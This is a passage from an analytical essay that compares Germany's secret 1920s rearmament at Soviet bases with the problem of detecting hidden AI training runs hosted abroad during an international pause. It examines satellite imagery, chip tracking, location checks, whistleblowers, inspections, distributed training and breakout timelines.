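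British opinion was divided, however. Morgan thought the Commission's work could never be considered complete, and in January 1925 the War Office wanted effective disarmament before the inspectors left. The government sided with D'Abernon because his view suited its larger aim of bringing Germany back into the European system. Trade was part of that aim, since British leaders believed their own economy could not recover without Germany's.

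Threats had worked while the Allies stood together. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, and Germany visibly sped up its disarmament. But the actual occupation in 1923 almost stopped the inspections. It was a punishment for unpaid reparations, so it did not directly test sanctions for illegal arms. Still, it showed the British how badly the French method could go wrong, and it left the Allies knowing less about the German army than before.

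A milder sanction worked better. Allied troops were due to leave the Cologne zone of the Rhineland in January 1925, but the Allies kept them there because the general inspection was finding faults in Germany's disarmament. By October Krupp had begun to demolish its great gun works, and in November Foch's committee credited the Germans with genuine efforts to disarm. The last troops left the zone at the end of January 1926.

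The Allies still occupied the zones around Koblenz and Mainz when the scandal broke, so they could have used the same method again and made closing the Soviet ventures a condition. Commentators in Paris were instead discussing whether Briand should give up these zones in return for permanent supervision of the Rhineland. Briand dropped the demand for permanent supervision a few days later.

The Allies also feared driving Germany towards Moscow. Germany's first attempt to join the League failed in March 1926, and in April it signed a new treaty with the Soviet Union. The treaty made the British worry that the two countries might line up against the West, but it made French opinion less favourable to concessions. Tanner believes that by the end of the year League members saw a German-Soviet alliance as a greater danger than the arms violations. On that view, Germany's partnership with the Red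 Army made the disclosure serious but also gave League members a reason not to pursue it.

This fear helps explain December 1926, but it explains the following years less convincingly. The British kept refusing to protest even about seaplanes and military bands, which had nothing to do with Moscow. They argued that the ambassadors' conference, where the Allies had handled such complaints, no longer had authority and that only the League Council could act. The conference was too divided to continue and broke up in 1931.

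A more lasting reason was that British leaders did not think German disarmament could be permanent, or that the violations were yet dangerous. In early 1926 Chamberlain wrote that if general disarmament failed, Germany would rearm some day and Britain could not prevent it. Treidler considers this belief perhaps the best explanation for the inspectors' hasty withdrawal. Four years later Milne, whose staff had compiled a long list of German violations, still did not regard the German army as a threat to peace in Europe. Without British support, France would have had to act with little help beyond Belgium's, as it had in the Ruhr.

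## Finding an AI training run hosted abroad

A large training run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity. People outside the host state can observe some of this without anyone's permission. They need documents, informants or access to the site to learn the rest.

Finding the data center may be easier than determining what it is being used for. Malaysia and the Gulf states already have large, legal clusters with foreign customers, so a forbidden run could take place at a publicly known site. Investigators would then have to establish whose model the chips were training and how much compute it had used.

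### The size of the target

The number of chips a run needs depends on their speed and on how long the developer will wait. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the run lasts 100 days, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

These assumptions are reasonable for Nvidia's H100. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the chip's maximum speed as about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and large training runs commonly reach around 40% of that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts (MW), or 1.2 kilowatts each.

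A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so one chip performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in that time. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP therefore needs about 2,900 chips and 4 MW of power. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP needs about 290,000 chips and 400 MW.

The GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a maximum speed of 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that speed and an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, the same runs take fewer than half as many chips and about a third less power:

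| Training run (FLOP) | H100s | Power | GB200s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 290 | 0.4 MW | 130 | 0.3 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 40 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 290,000 | 400 MW | 130,000 | 260 MW |

### Satellite and thermal images

Commercial satellites can photograph any country without the host's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the signs of a data center that an analyst can pick out when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, such as a large flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. Cooling equipment is the most useful sign because a large cluster needs so much of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how Epoch's researchers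 estimate a site's capacity from images of its chillers, together with building permits and hardware specifications.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how smaller clusters leave less of this evidence. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and typically has cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

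They conclude that satellite images reliably reveal undisguised sites above about 10 MW. By the H100 figures above, a 10 MW site could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a 100-day run. That is 25 times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a developer could go far above the ceiling at a site too small for satellite images to reveal reliably.

The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is also thin. It comes from one image-sorting program, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to find from scratch.

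Satellite images are much better for following a known site. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August.

Ordinary images show little about whether anyone is using a finished building, though thermal images may help. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that measures heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises images that show when a data centre starts operating. DataCentreNews UK reports that a future group of SatVu's satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. But heat shows only that the machines are busy, and running a popular chatbot would warm the roof as much as a training run.

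A host can also hide facilities from satellites. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined the inspection rules of 33 arms treaties and found seven bans on concealment, all in treaties between two countries. A host outside the pause would not be bound by such a ban and could build underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding the larger number would be difficult.

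If satellites had existed then, the Soviet Union could not have stopped them from photographing Lipetsk. An analyst would have seen the hangars and could have counted the aircraft, but could not have told from the images that the pilots were German.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Investigators can start with the chips and trace them to a building. Each chip would get an entry in a registry when it left the production line, and its owners would update the entry at every sale or move until someone confirmed that the chip was installed at a monitored site.

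Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically feasible because so few companies are involved. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. The companies' home governments would have to cooperate, but the host country would not have to do anything until the chips arrived.

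A registry that starts today would miss the chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs only about 0.3% of that million, or 3,000 chips.

New chips can also leave the recorded route. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Huang said in his defence that Nvidia had not known.

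Investigations of diverted chips can take much longer than a training run. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, American officials began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024. No charges were public by 1 December 2026, and the case may never lead to any. Even if the officials started on the last day of 2024, 700 days had passed by then, enough for seven 100-day runs.

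A registry would have worked well in the German case. If the Dutch government had demanded proof that Fokker's fighters had reached Argentina, their supposed destination, it would have discovered the lie without entering the Soviet Union, though it still would not have known where the aircraft were.

### Why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips

In a study they republished in 2025, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They doubt a search would succeed, because they think a government could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. Such a cluster draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide already had capacity for more than 10 MW. A government could also generate the power secretly with reactors like those on its warships.

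Chips are also closer than data centres to what a pause limits. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every large data centre would find no AI chips in most of them, and some would house classified government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, and inspectors could watch all of them.

These arguments are convincing for chips that have not yet left the factory. Somebody still has to search for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten consider that search the part of verification most likely to fail as clusters get smaller. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centre construction, but expect to learn more from the chips.

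A registry could correctly record that 6,000 chips were in Indonesia without showing who was renting them or what for. The companies that run the data centres have that information. Veld and Baker's *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* uses public data on 775 data centre projects outside the United States to estimate that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government could demand customer records from these companies even if the host country objected, although that country's law might forbid them to comply.

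### Checking where a chip is

A chip can also help prove its own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most common method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a message signed with a secret digital key. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Beijing is more than 4,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Beijing would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur. The chip's owner could delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but could not make it seem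 nearer.

Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. It fails if somebody extracts the secret key and uses it to answer from another machine. Rahman adds that many older chips lack the software the method needs and that their owners cannot always add it later. A host or operator could also disconnect the chips, though Rahman points out that if many stopped responding at the same time, the authorities would at least know something was wrong.

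American lawmakers are considering chip-tracking rules among other measures, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). One proposal, the Chip Security Act, would accept signals from the chips, inspections or company statements as proof of location. Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

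Location checks are designed to catch smuggling. If a developer rents chips in Malaysia and runs them remotely from its own country, the chips are where they should be and will pass every location check.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A hosted training run usually involves people outside the host state. The developer's engineers may do all their work from their home country, and its accountants have to pay the provider. These people are within reach of a government that enforces the pause.

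Rahman wants to reward people who report unauthorised training runs. The proposal is based on the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would do the same for violations of chip export rules.

Rahman rates such programmes as highly effective against companies but weak against governments, because insiders at another state's secret project are hard to reach. Foreign hosting falls in between, because a programme may be unable to reach a technician in a repressive host state but can still reach an engineer at the developer's headquarters.

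A reward set as a share of a penalty would pay nothing if the technician reported a local company that no foreign court could fine. The rewards for informers in Weimar Germany had a similar problem. A fixed payment would avoid it. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for protection and asylum but leaves out payment, because governments might see payment as bribing their citizens to betray them.

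Intelligence agencies could look for the people involved before anyone comes forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they identify researchers and organisations likely to break the rules. They could also set traps, for example by posing as a secret project that wants to hire staff or rent chips. The paper warns that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would be easier to detect than such research because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips.

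Intercepting internet traffic is less promising. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that most of the data in a training run moves between chips inside the building, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet. A developer that runs a rented cluster from another country needs to keep it connected, but its instructions would look like ordinary encrypted traffic. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment can help confirm an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby.

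The 2025 edition of Scher and Thiergart's study rates human sources, including spies, leaks and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. In the 1920s such sources exposed the aircraft factory at Fili but revealed almost nothing about Lipetsk.

### Power and building records

A data centre draws a high, steady load, whereas the load of most commercial buildings falls after hours. An electricity company could therefore look for suspicious customers in its meter readings. At 10 MW, the candidates include smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and several hundred ordinary data centres. At 1 MW, they include large hospitals, hotels and cold stores, so the readings alone would prove very little. An operator could also avoid the meter by generating its own power.

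Building records can reveal more where the public can read them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's researchers combine land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment. In Memphis, the AI company xAI had applied to run 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35. People could identify the violation only by comparing the photographs with the permit. A host country that wanted to protect a secret cluster could withhold its building records and close its airspace.

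Some useful records are outside the host's control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and that documents from the suppliers of these components could reveal a hidden site. A large order for chillers or transformers with no known data centre at the delivery address would be worth investigating. The French officers who read German trade catalogues in the 1920s used much the same method.

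The Soviet government would not have handed over electricity bills for the airfield at Lipetsk. Even accurate bills would have been little help, because an airfield uses too little power to stand out.

### Inspections

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, install cameras to make sure none leave, and compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, none of which is possible from outside. With enough access to the machines, they can also check whether the chips are training a model or running an existing one.

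Inspections have to be hard to predict. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill for listing "periodic" inspections, which would give an operator time to move chips before each visit. Chips are easier to move than aircraft hangars, though removing 290,000 of them from a site would take more than two days.

All of this needs the host's consent. The Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors in the 1920s but later accepted some from its main rival. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Soviet government got something in return, and a country that earns money by hosting forbidden training would also want something in return for letting inspectors in.

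Even when a treaty gives governments the right to inspect, they may not use it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that governments tend not to request special inspections of a country with a powerful protector. The researchers propose that unusual readings from monitoring equipment should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would make inspections of member states more likely, but it would not give inspectors access to a host country outside the treaty.

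### Smaller sites and better algorithms

Normally the chips in a training run exchange data after every step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model for many steps before combining their changes. Ordinary internet connections are fast enough for this, so the groups can be in different cities or countries. If a developer split the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run among 20 sites and needed 30% more chips to make up for lost efficiency, each site would have about 190 H100s and draw 0.26 MW. Better algorithms also allow smaller sites, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and 400 MW today would take about 5 MW after four years.

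The pace of improvement would probably fall under a pause that also restricted research. Rahman assumes improvement of 50% a year in that case, so the same model would need about 80 MW after four years. But new chips also provide more computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that one Nebraska data centre's computing power will grow more than fourfold by late 2028, while its power capacity grows by only two thirds.

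Rahman uses a simulation to estimate how large a training run a developer could do with groups of chips that each stay within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Two such groups could exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within two years, using $1.6 million of hardware. Thirty-four could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for about $31 million, though the model would be only as good as one from a well-planned run of 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at a single site. These figures are extrapolations, and the largest published run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about half the draft treaty's ceiling.

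*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer could divide a run among several cloud providers so that each part stayed below the size that providers must report, much as money launderers split up their deposits. To notice, somebody would have to combine all the providers' records. The paper warns that if distributed training keeps improving, outsiders could lose the ability within a decade to detect large runs by physical means.

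*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests asking internet companies to look for the traffic between sites, but notes that competent adversaries might evade detection. Rahman rates this method as very weak. The sites need to exchange less data than many household connections can carry, and the operator can disguise the traffic pattern.

Rahman instead recommends limiting the total memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. The models would then have to be smaller or spread over more sites, and an illicit run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost about 50% more. More sites mean more installers, landlords and technicians who might talk. Splitting a run therefore hides it from satellites but makes whistleblowers more useful, unless all the sites are in a country where reporting is dangerous.

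### Which methods depend least on the host

The table ranks the methods from least to most dependent on the host. The ratings are rough judgements for a 100-day run on H100s.

| Method | What it needs from the host | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 20 sites | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at one site | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Satellite and thermal images | Nothing | Fails | Probably fails | Works unless well hidden |
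| 2. Chip makers' and sellers' records | Nothing until delivery | Works for new chips | Works for new chips | Works for most chips |
| 3. Whistleblowers and intelligence | No formal help, but it can silence local staff | Fair chance | Fair chance | Good chance |
| 4. Location checks | An internet connection | Works for equipped chips | Works for equipped chips | Works for equipped chips |
| 5. Power and building records | Open and honest records | Fails | Weak | Works |
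| 6. Inspections | Entry to the site | Works at sites already suspected | Works | Works |

If the host refused all cooperation, investigators could still use the first three methods. These would probably be enough to locate a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, because a 400 MW site is hard to hide and so many chips are hard to buy unnoticed. Satellites could easily miss a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so investigators would have to depend on sales records and on someone willing to talk.

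Satellite images and sales records also show only where the chips are. To prove that a particular developer was directing the run, investigators would need evidence from its contracts, payments or staff. Much of it would be in the developer's own country, where the host country could not refuse a search.

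## What the secret programme was worth

How hard to search for hidden work abroad depends partly on what that work can achieve. By January 1933, when Hitler became chancellor, the German army had gained a lot of knowledge about modern weapons from its bases in the Soviet Union, but hardly any forces equipped with them.

A country preserves military knowledge through prototypes that have passed their tests, doctrine (agreed methods of training and fighting), and people who have used the weapons. A few hundred people can do this, but building forces takes factories, a great deal of money and many thousands of trained people.

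### What Germany had in January 1933

The six aircraft types the army had chosen after the 1931 season at Lipetsk were ready for production. According to Speidel, the two long-range reconnaissance types could also serve as light bombers. The school's fighter pilots had trained on ageing Fokkers, but he writes that they later needed only a very short course to fly the most modern fighters. The Reichswehr ministry also had an experienced group of air planners, who became the general staff of the Luftwaffe, the new German air force.

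The airmen had to work out much of their doctrine as they went along. When training began in 1925, the instructors had only their memories of the war and manuals from its last months, while foreign air forces had advanced since then. The permanent staff tried out new tactics in winter and taught them to the trainees in summer. The observers developed new ways of directing artillery from the air. By 1933 the army had training and combat manuals ready for a future air force. British pilots had dropped bombs from fighters in the First World War, so Speidel goes too far when he also credits Lipetsk with the first fighter-bomber.

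The gas trials were useful mainly because they discouraged the army from investing in gas. Mints (2023), in *Рец. на*, a Russian review of Johnson's *Faustian Bargain*, adds that the trials persuaded the Germans that gassing cities from the air would cost too much and achieve too little.

| | Ready in January 1933 | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Six tested types, with drawings and tooling plans | Production in quantity |
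| Airmen | About 450 flying personnel and a similar number of ground crew | Crews for a large air force |
| Tanks | Ten prototypes and the results of their trials | A tank in mass production |
| Tank officers | At most 30 graduates of Kama, and their instructors | Crews for whole divisions |

Lipetsk's 120 fighter pilots could have filled 13 squadrons of nine aircraft, with almost nobody in reserve. The army also had a few illegal squadrons in Germany, which it used for exercises.

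The Soviet Union learned from the same tank trials and already had the factories to use what it learned. Johnson reports that its yearly tank production rose from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932, when Germany had only its prototypes.

### From the bases to the wartime forces

The Heinkel He 45 and He 46 reconnaissance aircraft and the Arado Ar 65 fighter flew at Lipetsk, and the Luftwaffe's first squadrons used them. By 1940 these aircraft were obsolete. Germany's main fighter that year, the Messerschmitt Bf 109, first flew in 1935, two years after Lipetsk closed.

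Mints, summarising Johnson's book, writes that German firms designed the tanks and aircraft that Germany had in 1939 after 1933, and never tested them in the Soviet Union. But the designers relied heavily on earlier research and trials at Kama and Lipetsk.

The best example is the three-man turret of the Panzer III and Panzer IV tanks. It had room for a gunner and a loader, so the commander could concentrate on directing the tank. In the French Char B1 and Somua S35, the commander also had to load and aim the gun. German tanks also carried radios, while French crews relied mostly on signal flags. Mints traces both the turret and the radios to trials of experimental tanks at Kama, and says they help explain why German tank units outperformed the French in 1940. Johnson says in a 2024 paper that the Germans borrowed the three-man turret from a Soviet tank, the T-28. Mints and Johnson differ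 on whose idea the turret was, but both accounts support the view that the exchange with the Red Army mattered.

Even so, the turret can explain only part of the German victory. Most German tanks in 1940 were still lighter models without it.

Several officers who spent time at the bases later held senior posts in the Luftwaffe and the tank forces. Walter Stahr, the first head of Lipetsk, left the Luftwaffe in 1939 as a major general, and Speidel became a Luftwaffe general too. Oswald Lutz and Heinz Guderian, two of the German army's leading thinkers on tank warfare, both spent time at Kama. Lutz became the first commander of the German tank forces in 1935, and Guderian led a tank corps into France in 1940.

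Johnson (2021), in *Partners in Arms*, counts more than 40 later generals who "visited, studied, trained, or taught" in the Soviet Union. This is weaker evidence of the programme's value than it seems, because a general who watched Soviet manoeuvres for a week counts as much as one who taught at Kama for years. The army also picked promising officers for these trips, so many of them would probably have become generals anyway. The count also wrongly lists Guderian among the future marshals.

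Johnson's argument about the junior officers is stronger. Few Germans had practical experience of tanks or military aircraft in 1933, so those who did were in great demand as instructors. If 100 of the Lipetsk pilots had each taught six pupils in the first year, they could have trained 600 new fighter pilots, five times as many as the school trained in its whole existence.

### The dispute over the bases' importance

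Ian Johnson, who teaches at the University of Notre Dame, makes the largest claims for the Soviet bases. In an article by the university, he says that "without these bases, Germany wouldn't have had modern tanks or planes at all". In War on the Rocks, he calls technology the most important part of the cooperation and argues that Hitler could not have launched his wars without it. He adds that building and testing a few prototypes at a time cost far less than a normal arms programme.

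Johnson is less careful with the facts in some of his shorter pieces than in his book, as Mints describes it. In *Ian Ona Johnson's "Faustian Bargain"*, Johnson (2021) writes that Germany had begun to expand its army to 21 divisions before Hitler took power. In his 2024 paper, he says only that the army had plans for this by 1932, which is a much smaller achievement. In the 2021 piece, he also credits Germany with thousands of officers who knew the new weapons. That is hard to believe, because fewer than a thousand Germans took part in the training and the whole officer corps numbered about 4,000.

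Tanner considers it debatable how much the violations of the 1920s added to German strength in the late 1930s. He thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the small professional army that was meant to lead a larger one. Even if Germany had mobilised everyone it had trained illegally, it would have had fewer soldiers than France had on active service, and no heavy weapons. He thinks the secret research and testing mattered more, because they kept German industry from falling behind.

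A third view is that open spending after 1933 deserves most of the credit. German History in Documents and Images' *Tank Demonstration at a Harvest Festival in Brückeberg (October 1, 1935)* describes that spending. Within days of taking office, Hitler told the cabinet that rearmament would have first claim on the budget. The government borrowed heavily and expected to repay the debt after a war. It let the armed forces control their own arms budgets and gave them preferential access to raw materials. About 2,800 companies received direct contracts for war material. Krupp mass-produced tanks under the pretence that they were tractors.

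These views conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. Tanner's troop comparison shows that Germany could not have fought a major war in the early 1930s, and Johnson does not dispute this. To show that the bases hardly mattered, Tanner would need to show that Germany could have expanded just as fast after 1933 without them. His remarks about research suggest he doubts that it could.

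Spending clearly explains the size of the German forces, since the army grew from 100,000 men to nearly 4 million by 1939. Anyone who thinks it also explains their quality has to show that money could quickly have replaced years of trials and training. Johnson has to show that Germany had no good substitute for the Soviet bases and that losing them would have delayed rearmament long enough to change events.

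### How much time the bases saved

Nobody can measure the delay, but the programme's timetable gives a rough idea of it. The permanent staff at Lipetsk spent about a year preparing to teach. Systematic aircraft testing began in 1928 and led to the choice of standard types in 1931. The tank trials lasted from 1929 to 1933. Since this work could run in parallel, Germany would have needed about four years to repeat it at the same pace.

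After 1933 Germany could have done the same work faster, with much more money and no need to ship equipment secretly across the Baltic. It also had partial substitutes. The army had already moved observer training home, and aircraft firms had always designed their prototypes in Germany. The navy turned down a Soviet offer to build submarines and still developed good designs through its office in the Netherlands. The secret programme therefore seems more likely to have saved the air force one or two years than four. It may have saved more time for tanks, because pilots could train at civilian flying schools, while tank crews had no civilian equivalent.

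Johnson thinks one or two years would have mattered, because Germany rearmed too fast for Britain and France to match. France cut its army by 10% in 1933 and began serious rearmament only in 1936. Britain also made cuts at first. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, the head of the French general staff said France might be able to respond in about a year, if the government provided the money. British leaders agreed to Hitler's demands at Munich in 1938 partly because they thought Germany was ahead and wanted time to catch up.

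If Germany had started rearming later, Britain and France would have benefited only if they had still rearmed when they did. They were largely reacting to Germany, so they might have started later too. A shortage of German instructors would have helped them more, because it would have slowed Germany's expansion even after they noticed it. This is probably the best argument that the bases mattered, though it applies better to the training than to the technology that Johnson emphasises.

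The programme also harmed Germany. German engineers and factories helped build the arms industry of the Soviet Union, which Germany attacked in 1941. Johnson lists German tank features that the Red Army adopted, including welded hulls and gun sights, and says they helped shape the T-34, its main tank of the war. Mints points out, however, that the sale of German factory equipment was ordinary trade, not military cooperation. Mints also says that many German officers came home with contempt for the Soviet state and its army, which contributed to their disastrous underestimate of Soviet strength in 1941.

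### What small AI experiments could preserve

A developer under a training pause could also preserve its knowledge at little cost. Small experiments would let its researchers stay in practice, improve training methods and prepare data. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 H100s can complete about 55 training runs of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 100 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires no approval for runs this small. The developer could do them openly in its own country unless they fell under the treaty's separate restrictions on research.

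However, a method that improves a small model may do little for a large one, so researchers usually test it on progressively larger models before relying on it. A test at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days and is ten times the draft treaty's ceiling. A developer would be more likely to need a host state for a test this large, just as the German army needed Lipetsk mainly for flying armed aircraft.

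Hidden work could save a developer a lot of time, but the developer would still need a large cluster to train a frontier model, just as the army needed factories to turn its six aircraft types into an air force.

### How hidden research could shorten a breakout

A breakout is the move from hidden preparation to open, full-scale production. In AI, the length of a breakout depends on how quickly a developer can get a large cluster and how long training then takes. Better algorithms shorten training by reducing the compute it needs.

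The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, and the 50% that Rahman assumes under a pause that also restricts research, suggest how large this effect might be. Suppose a model takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train when a pause begins, and the pause lasts five years. At Rahman's rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6. At the faster rate it falls by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243:

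| Yearly improvement during the pause | Training time on 10,000 H100s | Training time on 290,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 8 years | 100 days |
| 50% | About a year | 13 days |
| Threefold | 12 days | 10 hours |

The bottom row is much too high for a secret team. The threefold estimate describes normal conditions, in which thousands of researchers share ideas and can test them on large clusters. Even 50% a year may be optimistic for a few dozen people with a few hundred chips. But AI systems already do part of the research work, and a secret team would still have that help if a pause left existing models in use.

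The developer's advantage over its rivals would also be smaller than the table suggests, because the rivals could do research legally. Suppose the secret team improved its methods by 50% a year and its rivals improved theirs by 20%. After five years the team would need about a third as much compute as its rivals for the same model, a lead of about one year at the threefold pace. This is a serious advantage, but by itself it would not let the developer do without a large cluster.

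Building a cluster takes longer than some of the training runs in the table. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, according to Finke's paper on ending a pause, and the developer would also have to find the chips. A developer starting without a cluster would therefore need at least several months to break out.

But a developer may not have to start from nothing, because the clusters that run existing models during a pause can often train new ones. If a developer still had 290,000 H100s when a pause collapsed, it could start a large run almost at once. The rules of a pause could lengthen the breakout time by keeping such clusters under monitoring, or by splitting them up so that nobody could quickly reconnect them. This would probably do more than trying to find every small experiment.

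### Does a pause store up progress?

Some critics argue that a pause would make progress more sudden without preventing it. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while the pause capped the largest training runs, creating a store of unused progress that critics call an overhang. When the pause ended, developers could apply all the improvements at once, and people would have less time to notice problems and adapt than if models had improved gradually. The critics point out that deep learning researchers with new hardware have often beaten earlier records quickly, using methods that already existed.

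The jump could be very large. Suppose a developer's available computing power doubles each year and algorithms become 50% more efficient. Its largest possible training run would then become three times as effective each year. After five years, the developer could jump to a run 243 times as effective as the largest it could have done at the start.

Supporters of a pause can reply that developers would have reached that level sooner without one. Large training runs produce the models that attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips and research. If such runs were banned, both would probably grow more slowly, so developers would store up less progress during the pause than they would have made without it. Safety researchers would also have had extra years to work.

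This reply is convincing about the total amount of progress, but it doesn't remove the danger of a sudden jump. Raising the ceiling in steps, as Finke proposes, would reduce that danger. Three tenfold steps would be enough to release a 243-fold store, with time between them to test the new models. Governments could also keep the store small by limiting the production of AI chips during the pause.

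These remedies work only while members keep to the agreement, and Germany abandoned its limits unilaterally. German History in Documents and Images recounts that Hermann Göring revealed on 9 March 1935 that Germany had an air force, and that Hitler announced conscription a week later. The army had tripled within two years of Hitler's taking power. Even so, Germany needed more than six years from January 1933 to prepare for a major war, because it had to build most of the factories and train most of the people after the secret stage ended.

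A developer with a large cluster already running would face no such delay. The argument about stored-up progress is therefore strongest against a pause that limits only the size of training runs and lets chips pile up, and much weaker against one that also controls the chips.

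## Does the precedent carry over to AI?

An opponent of a training pause could turn the German case into a general argument:

1. A party under a limit wants to evade it.
2. Another country gains by hosting the forbidden work.
3. Inspectors cannot see the work there.
4. If outsiders find out anyway, they do not respond effectively.
5. The work gives the evader an important advantage.

Therefore, a pause that does not cover host states will fail.

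All of this was broadly true of Germany, though the Soviet bases gave it much more knowledge than military strength. Each premise needs separate evidence for AI. "Fail" could also mean either that somebody completes a forbidden training run or that the pause does not usefully delay dangerous models. The Versailles limits failed in the first sense within a few years, yet in January 1933 Germany still had no tank in mass production.

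### Would a developer want to evade a pause?

The Allies imposed Part V of the Treaty of Versailles on one defeated state. In Tanner's view, such coercion cannot become a lasting agreement. But he blames the unstable peace less on Germany's forced disarmament than on the other members of the League of Nations, which never carried out general disarmament. A pause on AI training could avoid both problems if its members negotiated it freely and all stopped at the same time.

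Even in a freely agreed pause, each member may suspect the others of cheating. The Soviet Union settled the final text of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or stockpiling such weapons, and signed it at once. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), Soviet leaders did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own weapons, and regarded the treaty as worthless. Within two years they founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons.

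A pause would also have to restrain many developers. If 20 of them could afford a forbidden run and each independently had a 5% chance of attempting one, the chance of at least one attempt would be 64%.

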